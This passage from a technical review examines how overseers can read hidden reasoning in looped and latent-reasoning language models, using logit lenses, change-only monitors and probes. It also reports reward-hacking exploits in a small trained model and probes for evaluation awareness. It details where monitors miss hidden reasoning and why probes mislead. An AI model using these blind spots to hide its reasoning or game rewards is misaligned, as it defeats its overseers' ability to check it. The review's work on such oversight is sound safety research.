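| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Parcae | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
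| Rec-OLMo | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| LoopUS | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.5% |

The base Ouro models did best at iteration 3 or 4 and lost accuracy in the two iterations beyond their training depth. The Thinking models did best at iteration 1 or 2 in seven of ten comparisons, and their later iterations changed more predictions from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

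The Thinking models' scores on OlympiadBench rise steeply with more iterations, so this is no reason to stop them early. Their extra training on worked solutions may have made the later iterations better at writing solutions but worse at predicting questions. Either way, the best iteration for one task can be a poor choice for another.

The models' confidence also changed during the loop. A model is well calibrated if the words it gives a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. To measure calibration, Olszowiec and colleagues sorted the predictions at each iteration into 15 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, a group with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75% has a gap of 15 points.

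The average gap fell from 18 to 9 points in Ouro-1.4B and from 16 to 8 in Ouro-2.6B. In the Thinking versions, it rose from 13 to 18 and from 14 to 21. It hardly changed in Parcae or Rec-OLMo. An overseer using a decoded probability from Ouro therefore has to calibrate it separately for each version and iteration.

For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration had the correct word and the last one didn't. A majority vote among the iterations did not recover these words, as it never beat the best single iteration. The intermediate readings contain useful information, but a researcher would need a way to tell which iteration to trust.

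### What changes behind a stable word

Olszowiec and colleagues report that 73–88% of the change in word probabilities in Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo comes after the decision iteration. They conclude that later iterations mostly strengthen a choice already made. However, the figure averages each token's own percentage, so a token whose word is final at iteration 1 counts as 100%, however little its probabilities change. The result therefore largely repeats the finding that most words are final early, and can't show how much the later iterations contribute.

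Luo and Yu explain more precisely how scores can change without changing the winner. Suppose a question has three options:

| Option | Score at an early iteration | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 5 | +4 |

A leads by 1 at first and by 2 at the end. All three scores rise by at least 1, and a rise that all options share doesn't change their order. B, the closest rival, gains less than A, while C gains the most but starts too far behind to overtake A. Someone who knew only the early lead and the size of the largest change couldn't have ruled out a different winner.

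Luo and Yu compared Huginn's scores on 128 MMLU questions after 8, 16 and 24 iterations with its scores after 32. On average, a test based only on the size of the score changes could first guarantee the final answer at about 21.7 iterations, but that answer had first taken the lead at about 12.2. So after that point, the scores still changed by enough to overturn the lead if the changes had fallen on different options. Both figures require the final scores, so a model can't use them to decide when to stop.

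In Huginn, the later score changes displaced the leading answer somewhat more often than chance would. Luo and Yu took these changes for each question and reassigned them among the four options in all 24 possible orders. The leading answer stayed ahead less often with the real changes than with the reassigned ones, 78% against 82% on MMLU and 70% against 77% on the ARC Challenge. Ouro showed no clear difference.

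Even the leading answer can depend on how the researcher scores the options. Luo and Yu scored Huginn's answers once by the letters of the options and once by their full text, without listing the options in the prompt. The two methods gave the same final answer on only 22 of 64 questions. About 35% of intermediate answers differed from the final one when scored by letter, compared with about 7% when scored by full text.

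The hidden state can also keep changing while the word stays the same. Blayney and colleagues found that each repeated layer of Parcae and of a converted Llama model approaches its own fixed point, as in Huginn, whereas the states of Ouro-1.4B kept drifting over 128 iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues used a milder criterion, counting a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. In the re-read loops, 98–100% of tokens met this criterion, compared with 93–96% in Ouro-2.6B and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

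A simplified loop with a single number shows why some states settle. Let each iteration compute

new x = ρ × x + e,

where e is the encoded prompt and ρ controls how much of the old state survives. With e = 1, ρ = 0.25 and a start at 0, x goes through 1, 1.25 and 1.31 towards 1.33. With ρ = 1, it goes through 1, 2 and 3 and never settles. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with different values of ρ. At ρ = 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training depth, while lower values avoided both problems. Supplying the prompt again isn't always enough, however. In untrained models with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps, the states remained unstable even with re-reading.

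An overseer who reads Ouro only at the end of each loop can see the same word twice and miss a full round of computation in between. Blayney and colleagues found that each iteration repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer. Some layers mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the answer in the form a linear probe detects best, and the last layers refine the next word. In Ouro's later iterations, the logit lens's accuracy drops in the first layers and then recovers, which supports Wang and Reid's account of how each iteration converts the word-like state back.

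Ouro also seems to retrieve information from the prompt after the first iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues gave the models passages that stated the answer, then measured attention from the last prompt token to the answer in the last repeated layer. At iteration 1, no model gave the answer more attention than it would get if attention were spread evenly over the prompt. By the last iteration, Ouro-1.4B gave it about twice that share. This evidence is only suggestive, because earlier layers may already have retrieved the answer. In the same layer, the attention heads of all eight models kept their roles across iterations, so researchers may be able to map those roles once instead of repeating the work for each iteration.

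Small steps in the hidden state aren't proof that it has settled, either. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, tracked the steps in a 12-layer model that loops three separate groups of layers. The steps shrank within five to ten iterations but kept turning, by roughly 50 to 60 degrees each time in the later stages of training. A rule that stops when steps are short can therefore fire while the direction is still changing. Their own rule stops only when successive steps have become nearly the same:

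size of (current step − previous step) < threshold, twice in a row.

This rule preserved prediction quality at thresholds where the step-length rule did not. The state also moved further between the groups of layers than within them, so readings from one loop would miss the larger changes. Pappone and colleagues observed this in one small model and did not intervene to test what the steps contribute.

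### Whether harder inputs get more internal work

Olszowiec and colleagues found that looped models did almost no extra work on harder problems in MATH, which grades difficulty from 1 to 5. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of changes in the top word per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of tokens that settled differed by less than 3 percentage points. The iteration at which Ouro-1.4B's gate output peaked rose by only 0.08. If the models had done more work on harder problems, an overseer could have used the amount of work to find where hidden reasoning matters most.

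Other experiments do find an effect of difficulty. Huginn's top word changed 1.3 times per token on sums with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times on sums with three-digit numbers. The small arithmetic models in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* stayed uncertain for longer on expressions with more operations. Wang and Reid found that the riddle about the boot-shaped country took Ouro more iterations than a simple question about Paris. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports that in looped image encoders, a rule that stopped once the answer was stable used more iterations on harder visual problems, although it had no information about their difficulty.

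Much of the disagreement could come from averaging over long answers. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is, so a few hard ones barely affect the average. A model can also respond to a harder problem by writing more. If its top word changes 0.4 times per token, a 100-token solution contains 40 changes and a 400-token solution contains 160, but the average per token is the same. The small arithmetic models have to answer immediately, so any extra work must happen inside the loop.

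The studies also measure difficulty differently. The MATH levels describe how hard a problem is for people, which may have little to do with how many sequential steps it takes. The number of operations in an expression measures those steps more directly. Wang and Reid's riddles are more sensitive still, because they track one necessary concept at the point where the model needs it, but a few chosen prompts can't show how common the effect is. Even Huginn's result on sums is hard to interpret, because larger numbers also produce longer answers, so the model has more digits to predict.

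A fairer test would give one model the same problems with and without written reasoning, and compare only the tokens that state a result. For now, the MATH result is good evidence that an average over a whole answer won't reveal difficult hidden reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the models do equal work on every token.

### Showing a monitor only the words that change

One proposal for overseeing Ouro is to record its top word after every iteration and show a monitor only the tokens where that word changes. The monitor could then concentrate on the tokens where extra iterations altered the model's choice.

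Measurements by Olszowiec and colleagues indicate that, with six iterations, the method would flag 10–18% of the tokens in the four Ouro models' MATH answers, but 17–39% in their answers to the harmful and harmless requests. It would therefore save less reading on the prompts that matter more for safety. On Huginn, it would flag 58–72% of tokens and save very little. On LoopUS, a developer could start comparing at iteration 2 and flag only about 4%.

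The method would catch a late reversal. If Ouro's top word at the start of an answer changed from "No" to "Yes", the method would show the monitor both words, whereas the finished text contains only "Yes". It wouldn't show why the word changed, and many changes would be harmless differences in phrasing, such as "so" instead of "therefore".

The more serious problem is reasoning that leaves the top word unchanged. The first iteration might favour "Yes" because such answers usually begin that way, and a later one might arrive at "Yes" through a calculation that the text never mentions. The monitor would not detect that calculation. It would also miss an intermediate concept that never becomes the top word, and information that the model stores at one token and uses at a later one. If the software picks words at random according to their probabilities, the text can also contain a word that was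 not the top word at any iteration.

Changed words are therefore better for ranking tokens for closer inspection than for deciding which tokens a monitor can ignore. The monitor should still receive the full text. Developers could also flag large changes in probability, so that a shift from 51% to 99% doesn't go unnoticed. Before relying on the method, they would need to test it on models whose hidden reasoning they already know, to find out how often the important steps produce a visible change.

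### Noise in the starting state

Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the state from which each loop starts. The re-read loops hardly changed their behaviour, even with very strong noise. The carry loops tolerated weak noise, but stronger noise made them refuse harmful requests less reliably. Most of the answers that no longer contained a refusal still didn't carry out the request; many responded to a misread version of it. With even more noise, the carry loops produced broken text or fluent text unrelated to the prompt.

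The comparison is uneven. In a carry loop, the noise damaged the only copy of the prompt, whereas in a re-read loop it changed only the random starting numbers, which the model has learned in training to overcome, and left the encoded prompt intact. The result therefore doesn't show that re-read loops would still work if that encoding were damaged, and Huginn's answers collapsed when Wang and Reid weakened it.

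The result means that an overseer of a carry loop has to check whether the state still contains the request. The model's confidence can't replace this check, because the Ouro models became more certain of their words after strong noise had erased the prompt.

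## CODI: an answer that one lens misses and another finds

Another design besides looping also hides reasoning from a reader. The model works through a sequence of steps, as in a written chain of thought, but never turns them into words. It uses its final hidden state at one position as the input at the next, in place of a written token. Each latent step adds a position to the sequence that later positions can attend to.

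Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, an early model of this kind, in 2024. Its training starts from a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with latent ones, stage by stage, until all of them are latent. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argued in *CODI* that models forget too much between stages, and trained a model in a single stage instead.

During CODI's training, the same model performs two tasks. As the teacher, it writes out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it runs six latent steps and then gives the answer. The training loss is

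loss = α × teacher error + β × student error + γ × D,

where D is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". Training therefore pushes the student towards the state the teacher reaches after reasoning in words, but never specifies what an individual latent step should contain.

A version of CODI built on the small model GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the same model with written reasoning (44.1%) and well above Coconut (34.1%). Without D it scored 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also removed the last reasoning step from the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, so the latent steps replace text that stops just before the final answer.

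*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains that CODI's number of latent steps is set in advance. CODI therefore provides evidence about decoding hidden states, but not about how models choose their own depth. This evidence is useful because researchers can learn what to look for from CODI's written training examples.

### Intermediate results in the latent steps

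Shen and colleagues applied the logit lens to the latent steps of correctly answered problems. The lens's top five words included the expected intermediate results 97.1% of the time for problems with one such result, and 75.0% of the time for problems with three.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether a larger CODI, built on Llama 3.2 1B, uses these results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each current member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth, but did not show 24 at any latent vector. The same pattern held across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates.

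They then replaced each vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had a different intermediate value from the original and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Inserting a different second value at the fifth vector also changed some answers to the number that the new value implied, far more often than inserting a random vector did. This is good evidence that CODI uses the numbers the logit lens finds.

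By contrast, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) calls latent vectors faithful encodings of reasoning because they resemble the states of a model that writes out its steps. The resemblance shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions instead of single values. They looked for each step's result among the top ten words at some latent step, and for that result's operands either at an earlier latent step or in the question. They found a full correct solution for 65–71% of CODI's correct answers. Solutions taken from unrelated problems turned up only 2–8% of the time in the models they tested, so the search was not just matching numbers by chance. In a workshop version, they report that the search's success rate for the GPT-2 version of CODI fell from 85% for two-step solutions to 20% for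 five-step ones.

The latent steps may not improve accuracy much, however. Cywinski and colleagues trained one model to answer with or without them, and the steps raised its GSM8K score from 36.7% to 41.6%. In a similar comparison on the same base model, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the steps lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The model must work out some of the answer while processing the prompt, and a readout of the latent steps would miss that part.

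### The trained lens that found "10"

An informal experiment from 2026, described in a series of blog posts, applied a tuned lens to the Llama version of CODI as it worked on the same problem about the team. The logit lens again showed 8 and 16. The tuned lens also showed "10" at latent steps 1, 3 and 5, and the write-up concluded that this was a final answer the logit lens could not detect.

The correct answer to the problem is 24, but the write-up lists 10 as the answer without saying whether CODI produced it. If CODI answered 10, the lens may have shown the mistake as it formed. If CODI answered 24, the lens showed a number that was neither the model's answer nor a step towards it. Ten is the sum of all the numbers in the question (3 + 5 + 2).

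The lens was trained on 500 GSM8K problems, in three passes. Its target was the standard one, the model's own final-layer prediction at the same position, so it was not trained on correct answers. But 500 short problems are very little data for a map with about four million parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues trained each of their lenses on about 65 million tokens.

The experiment mainly compared lenses trained on different states. The lens that found "10" was trained on ordinary text positions. A lens trained on CODI's latent steps did worse and mostly reproduced the final layer's reading, which doesn't show the answer at those steps. The training target rewards reproducing the final layer, although the write-up calls this overfitting.

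The result also depended on which latent steps were used to train the lens. A lens trained on steps 1, 3 and 5 found "10", but it returned numbers even before the latent reasoning began. A lens trained on steps 3 and 5 did not find "10", and one trained on the even steps returned mostly text and line breaks. If the number were plainly present in the states, the lens's output should depend less on its training examples.

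A larger set of problems did not confirm the odd-step pattern. The final answer appeared among the lens's top words most often at steps 2 and 4. On a problem whose answer is 360, the lens showed 720 and 350. Neither number was among the most common answers in the training data, which makes it less likely that they were guesses based on frequency, but doesn't show where they came from.

### How a lens can do the sum itself

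A lens trained on the model's own output can still introduce content that the state it reads lacks. If later layers will add two numbers, a lens on an earlier layer gets a better score by computing the sum first.

A linear map is enough for this. Suppose a state stores the question's three numbers in three separate places. A linear map can add them to get x = 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. Suppose the decoder then gives each number n the score

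score(n) = n × x − n² / 2.

The scores are 49.5 for 9, 50 for 10 and 49.5 for 11, so the top word is "10" even though the state never contained a 10. There is no evidence that the trained lens did this, but the example shows that a lens can be simple and still make this error.

Changing the question would help to separate the explanations. If each member recruits 4 people instead of 2, the correct answer becomes 40 and the sum of the numbers becomes 12. A lens that showed 12 while CODI answered 40 would not be reading CODI's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe check decoded steps in a similar way, by changing a number in the prompt and seeing whether the decoded result changes as arithmetic requires. But a lens that did the correct arithmetic itself would also pass this test. Ruling that out requires changing the supposed answer inside the hidden state and seeing whether CODI's output changes to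 match. The experiment did not include such a test.

### A task with known steps

Word problems can have several valid solutions, so a missing number may only mean that the model took another route. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, first released in February 2026, avoided this with a task in which every intermediate value is fixed. The model receives numbers x_1, x_2 and so on, and has to compute

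s_1 = x_1, and then s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Liang and Pan trained a small CODI with three layers and six latent steps on this task.

With the inputs 3, 4, 10, 7 and 3, the values are:

- s_1 = 3
- s_2 = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13
- s_3 = 13 × 10 + 1 = 131, which leaves 31
- s_4 = 31 × 7 + 1 = 218, which leaves 18
- s_5 = 18 × 3 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, the answer.

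The table shows what the readout might look like under three patterns.

| Pattern | Latent steps 1–2 | Latent steps 3–4 | Latent steps 5–6 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values in order | 13 | 31 | 18 | 5 |
| Last value only | none | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| No visible values | none | none | none | 5 |

Liang and Pan located the values with the logit lens and with linear probes at each layer and position. On the shortest chains, which had three inputs, s_2 was readable at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with s_2, and was not readable at the latent steps. With four inputs, both intermediate values appeared in order in most training runs, but in some runs only the later one appeared.

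With five or more inputs, the logit lens usually showed only the last one or two intermediate values. This was still true for chains of 32 inputs, and allowing up to 20 latent steps didn't change it.

The arithmetic partly explains why. In the example, the third input is 10, and multiplying by 10 mod 50 discards information. An s_2 of 3, 8 or 13 gives the same s_3, 31, so the model needs only the remainder of s_2 after division by 5. It could compute that remainder without ever representing "13". Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 discard information this way, so the end of a long chain often depends little on its beginning.

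With a prime modulus, no input discards information. In the example, replacing 50 with 41 would turn an s_2 of 3, 8 or 13 into 31, 40 or 8 respectively. When Liang and Pan trained CODI with the modulus 41, the intermediate values on long chains were no longer readable and accuracy fell to 9%, compared with 44% for 50. Neither 48 nor 46 is prime, yet accuracy was 91% for 48 and 17% for 46, so the amount of information discarded seems to matter too. A second task, built from arbitrary lookup functions, showed the same contrast between functions that merge values and functions that keep them distinct.

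CODI computes the values in order on short chains, takes a shortcut on long chains that allow one, and mostly fails on long chains that don't. An overseer has the least to read on long chains, where a record of the steps would be most useful.

### Readable at every step, used at some

Liang and Pan also tested which copies of s_2 matter on the shortest chains. They took pairs of prompts with the same last input but different values of s_2, and replaced the state at one latent step with the state from the other prompt. Separately, they blocked the answer position from attending to the markers around the latent steps and to all but one of the steps.

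| Latent step | Output switches to the other prompt's answer | Accuracy if the answer position can attend only to this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| 6 | 0% | 28% |

The logit lens also found s_2 at step 6, but changing the state there didn't affect the answer. An overseer who edited only that step would wrongly conclude that CODI doesn't use s_2. The model had several copies of s_2, and the earlier ones were enough. In the second test, step 5 alone supported 47% accuracy, so the later copies are of some use too.

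### What a missing word shows

The logit lens did not find 24 in CODI's latent steps, most likely because CODI computes it afterwards. The training text left out the last calculation, and in Liang and Pan's model the final input reaches the answer position without passing through the latent steps. A lens reading of a final answer at those steps therefore needs stronger evidence than a reading of an intermediate result.

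The model may also hold a number that the lens doesn't show as the expected word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a problem in which 30% seems to appear only as "30", and another in which a missing 21 may be hidden in "210" and "2100". The model may also merge two steps into one, or keep only a remainder, as in the example with 13. In each case, a step would seem to be missing even though the model had done the work.

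A lens's failure to find a word is stronger evidence of absence when other tests agree. Liang and Pan's linear probes did not find the last input in the latent steps, although probes of the same kind easily found s_2 there. The researchers also gave the model a wrong last input, which lowered its accuracy. Restoring the correct states at the latent steps recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring the state at the answer position recovered all of it. These results are strong evidence that the latent steps don't carry the last input. Lu and colleagues' failure to find intermediate results in Huginn had no such support from other tests.

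## A probe that read the prompt instead of the computation

Liang and Pan had good reason to trust their probes' failure to find a value in CODI, because other tests supported it. A probe's success needs the same kind of support. If the prompts alone reveal which cases involve misbehaviour, a linear probe can identify those cases perfectly without detecting anything the model computed.

In the 2026 ICML workshop paper *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima demonstrated this on a recurrent-depth model with only 2.3 million parameters. Fatima wanted to know whether probing the states between iterations could replace reading the chain of thought.

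### Perfect scores at every depth

Fatima trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. By design, some prompts leaked information about the reward that the model could exploit.

Fatima then trained linear probes at every depth of the loop and measured their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two exploit cases scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest cases 0.7 and 0.2. The exploit case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives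 1.0.

The probes scored 1.0 at every depth. But Fatima had planned two control probes in advance, and both also scored 1.0. One was on the model before reinforcement learning, and the other was on the input embedding alone. A single bit recording whether the prompt contained the leak scored 0.99.

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of cases in its training data, and here the prompts already differed between the groups. The model looks up the input embedding, a list of numbers for each token, before any layer runs. A probe that succeeds on the embedding is therefore using nothing the loop computed. Because each layer only adds to the state, a trace of the leak can easily stay readable through every iteration, and the probes deeper in the loop could have scored 1.0 from that trace alone. The control on the earlier model supports this explanation, because that model had not yet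 received any reward for using the leak.

The 0.99 also means that the leak almost perfectly separated the positive cases from the negative ones. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of the share of positive cases that have the feature and the share of negative cases that lack it. At 0.99, the share of positive cases without the leak and the share of negative cases with it add up to only about 2%. If every positive case contained the leak, for example, only about 2% of the negative ones did.

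Fatima concludes that for this kind of exploit, in this architecture, the loop gives a monitor no information beyond what the input already contains. But the experiment can't show whether the loop contained an internal representation of a decision to cheat. The controls had already reached the maximum score, so a probe of the loop could not have scored higher even if that representation were clear.

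### Adding the cases that differ

A small invented example with two detectors shows what the data would need. One detector responds only to the leak, and the other only to what the model does.

| Case | Leak in the prompt | Model exploits it | Leak detector | Conduct detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | no | 0 | 0 |
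| E | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| F | yes | no | 1 | 0 |

On cases A to D, both detectors have an AUROC of 1.0, and no amount of similar data would distinguish them. Cases E and F, in which the model sees the leak but solves the task honestly, distinguish them. Over all six cases, the conduct detector still has an AUROC of 1.0, but the leak detector's falls to 0.75 because it ranks only four of the eight pairs correctly and ties on the other four.

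That could still look like a useful monitor. The comparison is clearer if the researcher keeps only the prompts with a leak. The leak detector then gives every case the same score, and its AUROC drops to 0.5.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, made this comparison for harmful requests in ordinary language models. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests scores the prompt 0.998, a probe for unsafe responses scores it 0.069, and the model refuses. Both probes are right, but an overseer who mistook the first for a predictor of behaviour would have expected the model to comply. The probe for unsafe responses had an AUROC of 0.983 over all requests and 0.973 among the harmful ones alone, so it was doing more than recognising harmful requests.

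Even the 0.973 leaves room for doubt. The model may refuse blatant requests more often than subtle ones, and a probe could then predict refusals from the prompt's wording. Other language models labeled the responses as safe or unsafe, so the probe may also share their mistakes.

### Controls for a misbehaviour probe

Four controls address the main ways in which a probe for misbehaviour can mislead.

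An input-only baseline tests whether the prompt reveals the label before the model has computed anything. Li and colleagues require a probe to beat a baseline on the input embeddings by at least 10 percentage points. No probe could do that on Fatima's data, where the baseline is already perfect, so the test would require different data. Li and colleagues also had to fix a leak in their original prompts, where the item numbers correlated with the labels.

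A linear baseline on embeddings can be too weak, however. A request may be harmful only because of how its words combine, and such a baseline could miss this even though the harm is entirely in the prompt. A separate text classifier that takes the whole prompt as input is a stricter comparison. If the probe uses states from after the model has started to answer, the comparison should also include a baseline on the answer. In the blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small Qwen model learned to copy a wrong answer that the prompt displayed and a faulty checker accepted. A probe on the generated tokens reached 0.998, but comparing the output with the displayed answer caught every case. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored 0.565, barely better than chance.

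Researchers can also run the same probe on an earlier version of the model, to check whether the signal was there before the training that produced the misbehaviour. Running it on a model with random weights shows how much a probe can recover from a network that has learned nothing. Researchers often shuffle the labels too, to check that the probe isn't just memorising its training examples. In the Qwen experiment, shuffling brought the score down to 0.54, which confirmed that the probe had found a real pattern, but that pattern was also visible in the output.

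Cases like E and F in the table, where the opportunity to misbehave doesn't match the model's conduct, rule out a probe that detects only the opportunity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a full set of such cases for a related problem. Researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, but test questions usually look like exams and real requests usually look like chat. Devbunova varied the prompts' purpose and format separately for Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probe classified as tests.

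| Probe's training data | Tests, exam format | Tests, chat format | Real requests, chat format | Real requests, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tests against chat requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the exam format. The second did much better, but the result may overstate how well it works. All the chat-style tests came from one collection of dialogues that also supplied training examples, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the collection.

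The last control is an intervention to test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A researcher could edit the state so that the probe no longer detects a leak, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the model stops exploiting the leak. As with edits along the Jacobian lens's directions, this needs a matched edit to unrelated content as a comparison. Even if the exploit stops, the probe may have detected only the leak and not the model's use of it, because hiding the leak from later iterations would also stop the exploit. Researchers therefore still need cases in which the model sees a leak but doesn't use it.

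Results also depend on the choice of intervention. Li and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly each of three interventions affected the model. One intervention's rankings were almost unrelated to those of the other two in all four model families, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.05.

### What a tiny model can prove

Fatima's model has about 1,500 times fewer parameters than Huginn. One counterexample from a model of any size proves that a perfect probe score can be uninformative, but it can't show how often published scores are uninformative.

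The confound has little to do with model size. The leak is in the prompt, so a model of any size would receive it, and an input-only baseline would probably work just as well. The finding that depth adds nothing is harder to extend to larger models. A larger model might learn exploits that take several steps to carry out, or use a leak on only some prompts, and its later states could then hold information that is hard to get from the prompt. Suppose a faulty checker accepts any output whenever the correct answer is a prime number. The model would have to work out the answer to determine whether cheating would work, so a probe on the input embedding should do badly. Fatima also expects probing by depth to help with some other classes of exploit.

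Devbunova's result shows that the problem also occurs in a model with 8 billion parameters. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts had mostly learned trigger words and typical phrasings. In one set of comparisons, their accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% on versions of the prompts that controlled for such patterns. However, most of the probes that Li and colleagues tested, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, beat the embedding baseline by the required 10 points. The failure therefore extends beyond toy models but does not affect every probe. Estimating how often it occurs would require systematically running the same controls on many published probes, including probes on looped models.

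The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can also change how its scores vary with model size. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured awareness of testing in four Qwen models of different sizes and changed only that wording. The correlation between score and size (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.94, −0.02 or −0.82, depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Anyone who compares probes across looped models, or across iteration counts, should repeat the comparison with several wordings.

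### Whether more iterations help Ouro report what it holds

Researchers also use probes to estimate what a model represents but doesn't say. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) asked whether extra iterations bring a looped model's statements closer to what its internal states represent. If they did, an overseer could learn more by asking the model.

Chen and colleagues ran both sizes of Ouro, in the base and Thinking versions, with one to eight iterations. The model saw a question with an answer and had to judge in words whether the answer was safe or, in a second test, mathematically correct. A linear probe made the same judgement from the state four-fifths of the way through the layers. The gap between the two is

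gap = probe accuracy − accuracy of the stated judgement.

The safety test used 16,000 examples to train the probe and 2,000 to test it, half of them safe. The maths test used 16,000 and 4,000, with half the answers correct. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the maths answers, and Chen and colleagues kept only problems that it solved 40–60% of the time. This was sensible, because a problem's difficulty then reveals little about whether a particular answer is right.

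The gap narrowed as the number of iterations rose, partly because the stated judgements generally became more accurate and partly because the probe slowly became less accurate. With invented numbers, if the stated accuracy rises from 60% to 70% and the probe's falls from 85% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, and a third of that change comes from the probe getting worse. Chen and colleagues interpret the probe's decline as a partial loss of the model's internal knowledge.

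That interpretation needs an input-only baseline, the control that Fatima calls mandatory, and Chen and colleagues don't report one. Many unsafe answers contain telltale words, so a probe may separate them from safe ones by vocabulary. Because Ouro doesn't re-read the prompt, traces of the exact wording could fade over the iterations, which would lower the probe's accuracy even if the model's assessment of the answer stayed intact.

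Chen and colleagues also argue that the best possible probe must be at least as accurate as the model's own statement, since the model computes the statement from its final state. This is true if the probe can be any function of any layer, but a linear probe on one layer has no such guarantee. Its accuracy can drop because the information has moved to another layer or taken a form the probe can't detect.

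The runs with five to eight iterations also went beyond Ouro's training depth. Olszowiec and colleagues saw the base models' predictions get worse past that depth, so a decline in these runs may not reflect normal use. Ouro's stated judgements were about answers from other sources, so they test reading more than self-knowledge, although Chen and colleagues call them self-verification.

Their second experiment tested self-knowledge more directly. For each of 50 concepts, Chen and colleagues computed a concept vector by subtracting the average state over 100 other concepts from Ouro's state for that concept. They added this vector to the state during one iteration, then asked Ouro whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran 64 trials per concept, covering every combination of the iteration the vector came from and the iteration it was added to. They then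 subtracted the rate at which Ouro reported a thought when they had injected nothing.

Ouro detected injections more often when it ran more iterations, especially for injections near the end. It became better at naming the concept only when the injection came in the final iteration. Chen and colleagues conclude that Ouro's awareness of its own states seems limited to that iteration.

As with some of the Jacobian lens edits, the vector may have made the corresponding word more likely without Ouro detecting it. Earlier iterations can still matter, since Wang and Reid's edits showed that Ouro's answers can depend on content from its second iteration. Ouro may be unable to report that content, so an overseer can't take its denial as evidence that the content is absent. Chen and colleagues present their study as preliminary and limit its conclusions to Ouro, since other training objectives might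 produce looped models that report on their earlier iterations more reliably.

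## Ouro at greater depth: what happens to the written reasoning

Anyone who monitors a looped model's hidden states also needs to know how extra iterations affect its chain of thought. The decoders described so far can miss plans that no single word expresses and content that the model stores for later, so an overseer still depends on the text for most of the reasoning behind an answer. If a model leaves more of its reasoning out of the text when it runs more iterations, the overseer has to rely more on the decoders to recover it.

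In October 2026 Wang and colleagues gave the two Ouro-Thinking models prompts containing hints and checked whether the written reasoning still revealed the hints' influence when the models ran more iterations.

### Measuring whether the text reveals a hint

The questions came from eight tasks in MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests. In five tasks (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), the prompt contains the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (law, general knowledge, and personal preference), it contains an extra fact that should affect the answer. In one preference question, for example, the model chooses among four morning plans, and the prompt adds that the user likes to start the day on autopilot.

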